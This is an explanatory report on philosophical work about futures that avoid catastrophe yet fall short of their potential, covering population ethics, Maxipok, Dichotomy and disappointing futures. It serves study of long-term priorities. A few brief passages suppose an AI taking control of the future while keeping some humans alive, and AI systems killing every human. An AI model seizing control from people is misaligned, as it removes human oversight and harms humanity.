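# Good but Far from the Best: Futures with Advanced AI That Avoid Catastrophe and Still Lose Most of Their Value

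## How a good future can fall far short

Most research on the long-term risks of advanced artificial intelligence deals with disasters such as human extinction. Philosophers have also begun to study the less obvious risk that humanity will avoid disaster, grow rich and stay at peace, yet build a future much less good than it could have. A comfortable civilisation might stay small when there was room for far more life, or it might depend on the labour of AI systems built to enjoy serving. In this report, the *shortfall* is the value lost in such cases.

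The standard example is common-sense utopia, a world that Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, describe in "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). A hundred billion people are alive at any one time, on Earth or elsewhere as they prefer, and all of them are wonderfully happy. Nobody suffers needlessly, and everyone is free to do nearly anything that doesn't harm others. People choose their groups and cultures from a wide range. Science and technology keep advancing without endangering the world, and people bargain instead of going to war. Humanity has stopped destroying the environment and repaired the damage, so Earth is a natural paradise. Animals and any non-biological beings suffer very little.

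Someone asked to picture an ideal society might well describe something like this. Because of what the description leaves out, moral theories differ sharply on whether this society comes close to the best that humanity could achieve.

### What common-sense utopia could be missing

A good future might fall far short because it is too small. Common-sense utopia has a hundred billion people, roughly twelve times the present population, but a galaxy contains billions of stars. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a civilisation flourishing across a whole galaxy could have billions of times the value of one that never leaves the solar system. The inhabitants of common-sense utopia might never notice anything missing, because adding more people elsewhere would do nothing for those already alive.

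Whether extra people make a world better is a question for population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. Three families of views matter here:

- On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing.
- On critical-level views, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive level, and a life below that level subtracts value.
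- On variable-value views, the value of a population depends on some combination of total and average wellbeing.

These views can give opposite rankings of the same two populations. Suppose that the same resources could support either a hundred billion people with a wellbeing of 90 each, or a trillion people with a wellbeing of 20 each. The totals are 9 trillion and 20 trillion, so on the total view the larger population is more than twice as good. On a critical-level view with a critical level of 15, each person in the smaller population contributes 75 and each person in the larger one contributes 5. The totals are then 7.5 trillion and 5 trillion, so the smaller population is better. It is also better on a variable-value view that gives enough weight to average wellbeing. A defender of the total view could therefore think that common-sense utopia uses its resources to support too few people,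 while a defender of a critical-level view might object to the more crowded alternative.

The length of lives raises the same difficulty. A future economy might consist largely of digital beings that each run for one task and are then shut down. Each could be happy while it ran. But on a critical-level view, lives that short might all fall below the threshold, and a future full of them could be worse than nothing.

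Such beings are examples of *digital minds*, computer-based systems that have, or may have, interests that matter morally. They could come to outnumber biological people many times over. The definition of common-sense utopia guarantees only that they suffer little. If people own digital minds and use them like any other software, those minds may be much worse off than they could have been, even without suffering. If death is bad in itself, switching them off could be an enormous loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe a danger in treating digital minds generously. They imagine a society that gives digital minds full voting rights. Because the digital population grows faster than the human one, digital minds soon hold most of the votes and eventually run most of society. Anyone who thinks that distinctively human values matter most could regard that outcome as the loss of nearly everything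 worthwhile.

Even the phrase "wonderfully happy" is open to dispute, because philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists hold that only the quality of conscious experience counts. Objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, which they say improve a life beyond the pleasure they bring. Preference-satisfactionists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want, in some suitable sense of "want".

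These accounts rarely conflict in practice today, because money, education and better health usually give people more of what they want and also make them happier. They would diverge in a civilisation that could design new minds. It could build what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "happiness machines", blissful beings who have no real autonomy and never grow. A hedonist might consider a future full of them close to ideal, and a world of striving, friendship and art a tremendous waste of resources. A defender of the objective list could say almost the opposite. Both could approve of common-sense utopia as described and still disagree about which version of it had lost most of its value.

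### Measuring the loss

To measure how much value a future loses, Moorhouse and MacAskill use a scale with two fixed points. Extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it, has the value 0. A *best feasible future* has the value 1 and is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so there is only about one chance in ten thousand of doing better. A future above 0.9 is a *near-best future*, or *eutopia*, and a future above 0.5 is a *mostly-great future*.

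Gambles supply the numbers in between. Take some future F and compare a guarantee of it with a gamble that has probability p of producing a best feasible future and otherwise ends in extinction. The value of F is the p at which the guarantee and the gamble are equally good:

v(F) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Suppose a future is worth 0.3. A 50–50 gamble between a best feasible future and extinction is worth 0.5, so it is better than a guarantee of that future. If the chance of the best outcome were 30%, the two would be equally good, and below that the guarantee would be better. Futures worse than extinction have negative values. A coin flip between a future at −1 and a best feasible future would be worth the same as extinction.

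This makes a low score a much stronger claim than it may seem. Anyone who gives common-sense utopia 0.3 has to accept that a gamble with even odds of extinction or something better than that utopia would be more valuable than the certainty of a hundred billion happy people living in peace. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that such judgements are not intuitively obvious, but they defend low scores for many attractive futures.

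Each moral view has its own best feasible future, so a world that scores 0.9 for a hedonist may score 0.01 for someone else. The percentile comes from an imagined probability distribution that reflects much better information than anyone has now, but not knowledge of how chaotic events will turn out. Moorhouse and MacAskill hold this benchmark fixed, since otherwise any action that improved every possible future would also raise it. The thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 are only conveniences, so going from 0.45 to 0.55 is worth no more than going from 0.1 to 0.2.

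The date of extinction in the gamble also varies. "No Easy Eutopia" describes a gamble between a great future and near-term extinction, while in Forethought's newsletter post *Is eutopia the default outcome* the extinction comes "in a few hundred years". The difference is small for anyone who thinks most of the value at stake lies millions of years ahead, but it could be large for someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries.

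Someone could believe that a coin flip between eutopia and extinction is more valuable than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, and still believe that it would be very wrong to impose that risk on everyone else. The scale ranks only outcomes and chances of outcomes, so people who think morality includes rights, or limits on what one may do to others, can use it without giving up those beliefs.

Some moral views, however, cannot be placed on this scale. Its numbers depend on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which applies only to someone whose rankings of prospects (sets of outcomes with a probability for each) meet four conditions. The person must be able to rank any two prospects. If they rank one prospect above a second, and the second above a third, they must rank the first above the third. Mixing the same additional prospect into two others in the same proportion must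 not change their order. And if one prospect ranks between two others, some mixture of those two must be exactly as good as the one in between.

Reasonable people may reject the first condition. They might say that neither a small traditional human society nor a vast digital civilisation is better than the other, and that the two aren't equally good either. For them, there may be no p that gives the right answer. Others reject the idea that outcomes can be good or bad from an impartial standpoint. Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly leave such views aside, without calling them unreasonable, and they call the assumption that all prospects are comparable very substantive. Their estimates of how much value a future loses therefore won't persuade people who reject that assumption.

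In a *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against imagining that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value must be hollow or barren. The present world with all its harm and pain removed would be a wonderful place to live, but it might still score very low because the best feasible future would be so much better.

### Where a shortfall ends and a catastrophe begins

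The usual definition of an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2013, is the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He divided such catastrophes into four classes using the idea of technological maturity, a state in which a civilisation has close to the greatest productive power and control over nature it could feasibly attain.

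| Class | What happens |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches technological maturity in a dismal way that nobody can later put right |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good |

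An existential catastrophe can happen even if humans survive. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes an AI that takes control and creates a future with almost no value, but keeps some humans alive, much as humans have conserved giant pandas. The end of *Homo sapiens* would not necessarily be a catastrophe either, because, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), successors with the same morally important capacities might take humanity's place.

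By "dismal" Bostrom means that a civilisation can achieve only a small part of the value that was otherwise possible. On a moral view that gives common-sense utopia a score of 0.01, a permanent version of it therefore seems to fit the third class. That class would also include the "unrecoverable dystopia" that the philosopher Toby Ord describes in *The precipice* (2020), a civilisation locked into a terrible form with little or no value, and most people would find it strange to put a free and happy world in the same category.

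Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and he deliberately leaves open how the range of possible futures determines that potential. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a problem with defining it as the value of the best future still open to humanity. A future can be open but extremely unlikely. A totalitarian regime could always choose to build a wonderful world, just as Carlsmith could always choose to jump out of a window, so the regime's takeover might destroy no potential under this definition.

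Greaves makes the same objection with a case in which a global dictatorship takes over and has a 99% chance of lasting until humanity dies out. It would be odd to deny that the takeover was an existential catastrophe just because there is a 1% chance that the best futures remain open. She concludes that potential has to take account of probabilities, and that it is natural to define it as the expected value of the future, which is the average value of the possible futures weighted by their likelihood. An existential catastrophe is then an event that removes a large fraction of that expected value. She suggests 90%, adds that 50% would also be reasonable, and accepts that the boundary is vague.

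Either reading can be true when the other is false. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the future has an expected value of 0.1 and that a best feasible future, worth 1, is still possible.

- Greaves's dictatorship takes over. Life under it is worth 0.001, and escape would restore the old prospects. The best open future is still worth 1, so nothing has happened on the first reading. The expected value falls to about 0.002, a loss of 98%, which is a catastrophe on the second.
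- The world settles permanently into a common-sense utopia worth 0.05. The best open future falls from 1 to 0.05, which is a catastrophe on the first reading. The expected value falls only by half, which is a borderline case on the second.

If the expected value had already been 0.05, settling into common-sense utopia would not have lowered it, but would still have left 95% of the best feasible value unrealised.

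The expected-value reading also has problems. Carlsmith notes that bad news could count as a catastrophe. If astronomers found that the universe was much smaller than they had thought, the expected value of the future would drop, although nobody had damaged anything. Greaves addresses this sort of case by imagining people who live under a dictatorship and discover that it is permanent. Their discovery is evidence of a catastrophe that happened earlier, when the dictatorship took power. She proposes to count only the loss that an event would itself cause, and to ignore what it reveals. Under this rule, neither their discovery nor the astronomers' counts as a catastrophe.

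Carlsmith's other worry is harder to resolve. Applying the definition requires a view about how good the future is likely to be, and people disagree about that. An optimist who expects a near-best future would see a permanent common-sense utopia worth 0.05 as a catastrophe, while a pessimist might see it as roughly what humanity was likely to get. Ord also suggests a third reading, on which potential is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible policy. Greaves rejects it because many of the catastrophes people fear, such as a permanent dictatorship, are cases in which humanity does not follow the best policy.

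Greaves's reading gives the more useful boundary because it separates catastrophes from shortfalls. A catastrophe is a drastic and lasting drop from what humanity could previously expect, while a shortfall is the distance between a surviving future and the best feasible one. A shortfall does not require anything to go wrong at a particular time. Greaves observes that never settling space is hard to describe as an event, so it may not count as an existential catastrophe even if settling space would have been enormously good.

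Lasting losses can also be too small to be drastic. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world government that makes civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. Preventing that loss would be a *trajectory change*, a lasting change in the value of the long-term future that does not come from preventing an existential catastrophe. Such changes count for little under Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

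Some researchers have stayed out of these arguments. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger examined twenty-nine directions for technical AI research for how each might reduce the risk of human extinction. They mentioned Bostrom's permanent stagnation and flawed realisation under the heading "Suboptimal futures" but excluded both, because they thought the word "existential" did not naturally cover these outcomes and few readers would be confused by their absence. They also wanted to avoid a debate about what makes a future suboptimal. They thought computer scientists could agree fairly easily on what human extinction is and on the need to prevent it, but expected much less agreement on what benefits humanity, since people's preferences are ill-defined, change over time and conflict with one another.

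## The view that avoiding catastrophe matters most

Critch and Krueger set suboptimal futures aside mainly because people can agree more easily on what extinction is. Bostrom had already given a more ambitious reason to concentrate on catastrophe in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which argues that the future could be so large that even a tiny reduction in the risk of losing it matters more than almost anything else an altruist could achieve.

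He began with the energy that stars radiate into empty space, which an advanced civilisation could use to support worthwhile lives. He put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, at about 10¹³. If each star supported 10¹⁰ biological people, the supercluster would have a population of 10²³. Minds running on computers could be far more numerous. Bostrom assumed that machinery around one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ at most. The number of minds that could exist at once is then

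10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

On that estimate, each century of delay in settling the supercluster costs about 10³⁸ human lives.

Although these figures seem to favour rapid progress, Bostrom concluded that utilitarians who accept the total view should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now might bring settlement forward by only a few years or decades. Suppose that a settled civilisation would last a billion years and be equally valuable throughout. Starting ten million years late would lose 1% of its value, the same as the expected loss from an extra percentage point of extinction risk. A ten-year delay would lose only as much as an extra millionth of a percentage point of risk. People who care only about those already alive have more reason to want speed, since the living could die before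 the benefits arrive.

Bostrom later extended the argument to anyone who acts out of impersonal concern for humanity. Under his maxipok rule, such people should "maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He offered the rule only as "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion". He also left open whether it is best followed by tackling particular dangers directly or by improving society more broadly.

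### Beckstead's adjustment

"Astronomical Waste" compares making the future arrive sooner with making it more likely to arrive at all. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead pointed out that people might also be able to make it better. He pictured the world's development as a set of graphs showing how variables such as wealth, happiness and scientific knowledge change over time. Saving a child's life has benefits soon afterwards, and may also speed up development by making a country slightly richer. A trajectory change, by contrast, alters the shape of the graphs for a very long time. Beckstead considered preventing an existential catastrophe an extreme example of a trajectory change.

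The US Constitution is a milder example. The men who wrote it could easily have written something different, and changing it is now difficult. Beckstead thought that some of the values, norms and political systems of the far future might similarly depend on present choices.

Beckstead agreed with Bostrom that the effect of our actions on the far future matters most, but he denied that the size of the future is enough to show that reducing existential risk is the best way to improve it. Preventing extinction would be much better than improving social norms so that the future goes one millionth better, but which problem is better to work on also depends on how much other people are already doing about each and how much difference more effort would make. He suggested the more general aim of improving whatever parts of the far future depend on what people do now. He thought this gave some support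 to broad projects such as improving education and political institutions, since nobody can predict most of the small changes that turn out to last.

Bostrom replied by email that one could keep weakening a principle until it said only "do what is best", which would be correct but useless. He noted that becoming permanently stuck in a radically suboptimal state already counts as an existential catastrophe. He wrote that the concept would be most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and he mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. He conceded that some things, such as the world's values and its ability to coordinate, might make the future better or worse by degrees.

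### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Guive Assadi took up this disagreement in *Beyond Existential Risk*, which appeared in January 2026. They compare an action, x, with a baseline, b, in which someone simply wastes the time or money under their control. The comparison needs four quantities:

- Px is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe if the person does x.
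- Pb is the probability of avoiding one under the baseline.
- Kx is the expected value of the future if the person does x and no existential catastrophe happens.
- Kb is the expected value of the future under the baseline if no existential catastrophe happens.

If a catastrophe has a value of zero, the future is worth PxKx in expectation with the action and PbKb without it. The difference between them has two parts:

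PxKx − PbKb = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The first part, (Px − Pb)Kb, is the action's *existential impact*, the value it adds by changing the probability of catastrophe. The second, Px(Kx − Kb), is its *trajectory impact*, the value it adds by making futures without a catastrophe better. Either part can be negative.

The two parts conflict in the example of the world government that makes civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. In this example, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control.

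Suppose that bioterrorism is the only threat, and let the value of the surviving future without a world government be 1. Then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1, Kb is 1 and Kx is 0.95:

- Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01
- Trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05
- Overall impact: 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

The world government eliminates the risk that terrorists cause extinction, but it makes the future about 4% less valuable in expectation. Maxipok still implies that it should be formed. The example shows that a 1% risk of losing everything can be less bad than the certainty of losing a modest fraction forever. It doesn't show that prioritising survival is usually wrong, because forming the government would have been the better choice if the original risk had been above 5%.

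### Dichotomy

Such conflicts would be rare if all surviving futures were about equally good. MacAskill and Assadi think the best defence of Maxipok depends on an assumption of this kind, which they call *Dichotomy*. It is about the difference that intelligent life originating on Earth makes to the value of the universe, and it holds that the probability distribution of that difference is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take". Many possible futures lie in a cluster near zero, many in a cluster at some high value, and few between them, and no action can move the future outside the two clusters.

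They also state Maxipok more precisely. In the decisions with the highest long-term stakes, any action that is near-best overall must be close to near-best in its existential impact. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

Dichotomy supports this claim only if people can meaningfully change the probability of the low-value cluster, and if differences within each cluster are very small compared with the gap between them. The second assumption is more demanding than it looks. A civilisation that falls from 1 to 0.95 would still count as a very good future on most groupings, but in the world-government example that fall outweighed a one-point cut in extinction risk. If people can change the probability of catastrophe by only a percentage point or so, differences within the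 upper cluster stop mattering only when they are a small fraction of a point.

Dichotomy also has an obvious counterexample. Suppose someone becomes the permanent dictator of the whole world. The dictator might want to make the world as good as possible, as bad as possible, or anything in between.

MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments that might still support Dichotomy. The first is that good futures have a wide "basin of attraction", so that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%. The second is that value has an upper bound low enough for most surviving civilisations to come close to it. The third is that the best uses of resources are so much better than the rest that a civilisation either finds them or achieves almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi reject the first two and are agnostic about the third. They also have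 two more general objections.

### Divided resources

The first objection is that nobody may control the whole future. Different groups could settle different parts of space and build very different societies. Each group's share might be roughly proportional to its power when settlement began. Even if the best use of resources is vastly better than any other, some groups might adopt it while others do not.

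Suppose that the best use produces a thousand times as much value per unit of resources as anything else people are likely to do. If a share s of all resources goes to groups that adopt it, the value of the future, on a scale where the best use of everything is worth 1, is

s + (1 − s) ÷ 1,000

A future in which nobody adopts the best use of resources is worth 0.001, and one in which 30% of resources go to it is worth about 0.3. Every value between the two extremes is possible. A single future can contain both good and bad uses of resources, so the huge difference in value between those uses does not divide these futures into two clusters.

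Small changes in the division then matter a lot. Raising the share from 30% to 31% would add about 0.01 to the value of a surviving future, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would add about 0.003 to expected value. The change in the division is worth more unless extinction is very likely anyway, even though it is too small to count as preventing an existential catastrophe.

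The same problem arises if most civilisations tend towards an ideal form, since some groups might start too far from it to move towards it. It can also arise within one group. A person might spend part of a fortune on personal pleasures, part on something truly valuable, and part on a mistaken moral cause.

If value has a low upper bound, a modest share of resources could be enough to get close to it. MacAskill and Assadi argue that dividing resources is then harmless only if the groups holding the rest don't produce anything bad. If some of them create great suffering, and there is no comparable limit on how bad things can get, the total value could fall anywhere from somewhat good to almost as bad as possible.

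### Uncertainty about the clusters

The second objection is that nobody knows whether civilisations will converge, whether value has a bound, or how good the best uses of resources are. Someone uncertain about these questions should average over the possible answers, and the resulting distribution may not have two clusters.

Suppose someone gives equal weight to two theories. On the first, every future is worth either 0 or 1, and on the second, the values of futures are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The probability of a future worth between 0.1 and 0.9 is zero on the first theory and 80% on the second, so for this person it is 40%. With that much probability on intermediate values, many actions could improve a surviving future without preventing a catastrophe.

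This reasoning assumes that the same amount is at stake on both theories. If the best future were worth 1,000 on the first theory and only 1 on the second, all the intermediate futures on the second theory would fall in the bottom thousandth of the combined scale, and two clusters would reappear. MacAskill and Assadi therefore ask whether the best futures are much better if Dichotomy is true than if it is false, and they answer separately for each of the three arguments.

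Even if moral realism is correct, and some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, people may not converge on acting on those claims. Someone who expects convergence might think that it depends on realism and that less would be at stake if realism were false. But if realism is true, people might still understand what morality requires and not care enough to do it. Less probably, people who expect a moral argument to change their minds could commit their resources before hearing it or make sure they never hear it.

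The difficulty for bounded views of value is comparing how much is at stake on different moral theories. One method treats the difference in value between a worthless world and the best possible one as equal on every theory. Another does the same for some familiar difference, such as that between the actual world and one in which one more person stubbed a toe today. MacAskill and Assadi try five methods, and none makes the best future more valuable on a bounded view with a reasonable ceiling than on an unbounded one.

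The third argument is stronger. On two of the five methods, the best futures are more valuable if the best uses of resources are extremely good. But the same methods are troubling because they can give unlikely theories more weight than likelier ones. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the best use of resources is a thousand times as good as typical uses, and a 1% chance that it is a hundred thousand times as good. The first possibility adds 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 to the expected value, and the second adds 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000. A 0.1% chance that the best use is ten billion times as good would add ten million. Unless confidence falls quickly enough as the claims become more extreme, the expected value grows without limit and depends almost entirely on the most extreme claims.

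MacAskill and Assadi conclude that these methods probably give too much weight to theories with enormous potential gains. This is a reason to distrust this defence of Dichotomy, but it doesn't refute it, since they also say that philosophers have not agreed on how to compare theories. Their objection about divided resources is stronger because it would apply even if the defence succeeded.

### Replies to the argument

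After MacAskill and Assadi (2026) posted *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, on the Effective Altruism Forum, several readers defended the principle. The most detailed replies came from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*). He wrote that asking whether Maxipok is false is a kind of category mistake, because a heuristic should be judged by its usefulness rather than its truth. It is useful if it gives good answers often enough, compared with other heuristics the same people might have used. He distinguished Maxipok from "strong maxipok", the claim that practically everyone trying to do good impartially should adopt it as a guiding principle, and said he had argued against that claim himself. He also doubted that Bostrom would have endorsed the exact version in the paper.

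This reading is fair, since Bostrom called Maxipok a rule of thumb, and the world-government example shows only that the rule has exceptions. Cotton-Barratt wanted practical guidance on finding better options before giving up the rule. He thought that MacAskill and Assadi had suggested alternatives without showing that pursuing them would work better than following Maxipok.

He also suggested that a weaker form of Dichotomy might be enough. Many things could become permanent and keep humanity from the best outcomes. He thought most of them would leave a world less than 10% as good as one without lock-in, and would therefore be existential catastrophes. He accepted that a future divided equally between good and bad uses of resources could be an exception.

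If he is right, permanent authoritarian control would usually destroy more than 90% of the future's value, and the 5% loss would be an unusual case. Forming the world government would then probably be a catastrophe, so following Maxipok might mean opposing it after all.

But this defence changes what following Maxipok involves. Suppose an action moves one percentage point of probability from comfortable worlds worth 0.05 to wonderful worlds worth 1, which adds 0.0095 to the expected value of the future. If only extinction counts as a catastrophe, all of that gain is trajectory impact. If the comfortable worlds count as catastrophes too, the gain comes from making a catastrophe less likely, and Maxipok favours the action. Someone who accepts the weaker Dichotomy can keep the principle, but may have to spend much of their effort keeping peaceful and prosperous futures from falling far short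 of the best ones.

Another forum commenter thought that dividing resources among a vast number of groups, rather than the small number MacAskill and Assadi seemed to have in mind, could support Dichotomy. Good and bad choices would then average out, most surviving futures would have similar total value, and the main task would be to survive until the division took place.

A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Each group controls an equal share of resources and has an independent 50% chance of putting them to their best use. With two groups, the standard deviation of the share that goes to the best use is about 35 percentage points. With ten thousand groups, it is half a point. This result depends on the groups choosing independently. If they all inherited their values from the same few institutions, they could succeed or fail together. And if the average were 30%, survival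 would reliably produce a future worth about 0.3, still a large shortfall. The commenter's argument supports concentrating on survival only if people can do little to raise the average beforehand, as the commenter believed.

A more practical reply was that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values, or even which decision-making procedure, to make permanent. The commenter feared that abandoning Maxipok would bring people closer to "pivotal acts", drastic steps that one group takes to settle the future for everyone. Toby Tremlett (2025), inviting contributions to an online discussion in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, had asked whether any work to increase the value of the future has as wide moral support as reducing extinction risk does.

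Some of the proposals in *Beyond Existential Risk* might attract that kind of support, because they delay permanent decisions without choosing between values. Governments could agree to a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, or write treaties that expire unless the parties renew them. And people who agree on the goal of survival may still disagree about how to achieve it. A reader of the newsletter version of *Against Maxipok* complained that people don't even know whether to slow AI development or press ahead in the hope of making AI safe before someone less careful builds it.

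### Minimal and expansive longtermism

People can put catastrophe first without believing that futures fall into two clusters. They could believe that the quality of surviving futures varies enormously and still doubt that anyone knows how to improve it. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) gives this position some support. It examines how much the usual argument for strong longtermism proves. Strong longtermism is roughly the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their impact on the far future.

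That argument begins with the claim that nuclear weapons, AI and biotechnology create a worrying risk of existential catastrophe, and that society could do much more to reduce it. A typical low estimate of the number of future lives is 10¹⁶, nearly all of them more than a century away. Cutting the probability of extinction by one in a million would then save ten billion lives in expectation, far more than anyone could achieve by helping only people alive in the next hundred years.

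Greaves and Tarsney accept this argument for the sake of discussion, but point out that it establishes only *minimal longtermism*, the view that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources to these technological risks. Many longtermists seem to hold a more far-reaching view, *expansive longtermism*, which differs from the minimal view in three ways.

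| | Minimal longtermism | Expansive longtermism |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to improve the far future | Perhaps only work on technological existential risks | A very wide variety |
| Decisions in which the far future matters most | Perhaps only a few, such as how to spend philanthropic money | Nearly all |
| Resources needed before the far future stops taking priority | Perhaps less than 2% of world GDP | Possibly more than 50% of world GDP |

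Work on catastrophes has an advantage over work to improve moral values or political institutions, because it is obvious why extinction would last. Liberal democracies, totalitarian surveillance states and exploitative oligarchies might all be stable in the long run, in which case promoting democracy now could have enormous benefits. But motivated and talented people have tried to change values and institutions for thousands of years, often in opposite directions, and Greaves and Tarsney see no clear mechanism that would make an improvement permanent. Any estimate of the benefits depends heavily on subjective probabilities.

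They find only a couple of more promising options outside technological risk, such as investing money for altruists in the distant future to spend and encouraging the settlement of space. The second may not be a real exception, since they note that humanity would achieve only a tiny fraction of its potential if it never left Earth. That would be an existential catastrophe on the broad definition common among researchers.

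Greaves and Tarsney don't conclude that improving values and institutions is a mistake, and they acknowledge that the case against it also depends on subjective probabilities. But they suggest that people might reasonably start out confident that any given choice has an extremely small effect on the long-term future, and change their minds only a little in response to weak evidence.

MacAskill and Assadi think that advanced AI could provide the missing mechanism by enforcing laws or constitutions indefinitely, and they consider some form of lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. They add that doubts about lasting effects would not justify Maxipok. If nothing but the end of civilisation had permanent consequences, the right rule would be to maximise the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives. AI systems that killed every human could carry on such a civilisation,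 so this rule would give people no reason to work on preventing an AI takeover.

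## The view that most surviving futures lose most of their value

Greaves and Tarsney doubt that anyone knows how to make a surviving future better. Other writers conclude that if nobody makes a special effort to improve them, most surviving futures would lose most of the value they could have had. They think this would happen even if humanity escaped every disaster and the people alive at the time had few complaints.

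### Disappointing futures

Michael Dickens gave an early version of this view in *“Disappointing Futures” Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* (2020). In a *disappointing future*, humanity survives and avoids both collapse and dystopia, but civilisation never realises its potential. His main example is the *naively extrapolated future*, in which the trends of the past few centuries continue. The population levels off at about ten billion, and everyone is rich by today's standards but only somewhat happier. Nobody settles other planets, and people still ignore the suffering of wild animals, which Dickens thinks far outweighs human happiness. He didn't think this future was the most likely, but he thought most people would describe something like it if asked what the world will be like in a thousand years.

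He also describes three more general ways for the future to disappoint, each of which depends on a disputed moral premise:

- Humanity never leaves the solar system. Dickens suggests that a civilisation spread across the galaxy could contain a trillion times as many happy lives as exist today. Losing them is a disaster on the total view, but not for someone who thinks an outcome can be good only if it is good for somebody.
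- Wild animals go on suffering, perhaps on many planets if settlers take nature with them. This matters to anyone who gives animals moral weight, whatever they think about creating happy people, and it could make the future worse than extinction.
- Civilisation spreads widely but uses its resources inefficiently. Most of its energy goes on things like heating and transport, and people keep their human bodies even though other kinds of beings could flourish more on the same energy. This again matters mainly on the total view.

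For the first case, Dickens supposes that extinction, survival on Earth alone and settlement of the galaxy each have a probability of one in three, and that settling the galaxy is a trillion times as good as staying on Earth. If a future on Earth is worth 1, moving a probability of one billionth from staying on Earth to settling the galaxy gains about 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000. Eliminating the risk of extinction by moving its probability to staying on Earth gains a third.

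But this assumes, as Dickens says in a note, that a humanity saved from extinction would always stay on Earth. If it were as likely to settle the galaxy as any other surviving humanity, eliminating extinction would gain about 10¹² ÷ 6. Ensuring that no surviving civilisation stayed on Earth would gain about 10¹² ÷ 3, which is twice as much, not a trillion times as much. The corrected example still supports his main claim, which is only that disappointing futures and existential catastrophes are problems of roughly similar size.

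Several of Dickens's reasons for expecting disappointment concern people's motives. He thinks life has improved mainly because people could gain from trading with each other. Animals and people who don't yet exist have nothing to trade, so nobody profits by helping them. People also tend to act on their moral beliefs only when it is convenient. In a 2015 Gallup poll, 32% of respondents said that animals should have the same rights as people, but only about 5% of people are vegetarian. Dickens argues that slavery ended in the developed world only once industrialisation had made it largely unprofitable. If creating happy beings other than one's own children is never profitable, people may never do much of it.

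Dickens adds that people might fail to agree on values even after long reflection, because the order in which they hear the arguments could affect their conclusions. Selfish people might outcompete altruists. People might also not settle other planets, which offer few of the economic opportunities that drew migrants to new parts of the Earth. Hardly anyone has wanted to settle even Antarctica. Dickens also thinks people underestimate how often things stay the same, and notes that the economist Bryan Caplan won 20 out of 20 bets, mostly by betting on the status quo. But those bets covered years, and Dickens grants that the world changes dramatically over centuries. He deliberately presented only one side of the argument, and found his own reasons plausible but not strongly compelling.

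Dickens had trouble finding numerical estimates. Three published estimates of existential catastrophe over periods longer than a century came to roughly 25–50%. For disappointing futures he found only informal guesses about related questions, such as whether intelligent life from Earth will settle the whole galaxy. The essayist Brian Tomasik put the chance of that at 50%, the forecaster Pablo Stafforini at 10% and Dickens himself at 20%. Stafforini later commented that he would put very little weight on his own answers. Dickens therefore surveyed a Facebook group for effective altruists, and twelve people replied.

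| Outcome | Mean probability | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity achieves its long-term potential | 19% | 8% |
| Civilisation lasts and avoids dystopia, but never achieves its potential | 39% | 40% |
| The long-term future is better than today, but less than 1,000 times better | 41% | 40% |

The mean probabilities for the first two outcomes leave 42% for existential catastrophe, so on average the respondents thought a disappointing future about as likely as a catastrophe. But on every question, at least one person answered 0.1% or less and at least one answered 90% or more. The survey can't establish a probability, because it had only twelve respondents, all from one online group, and they seem to have interpreted the questions differently. Still, their answers suggest that people who have thought about the long-term future don't consider a disappointing one far-fetched.

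The comparison with published estimates of catastrophe has a further problem. A commenter pointed out that Bostrom and Ord seem to have included disappointing futures in their estimates. Ord gave humanity about even odds of avoiding every existential catastrophe and fulfilling its potential, and his other figures imply that existential catastrophes make up all of the remaining 50%.

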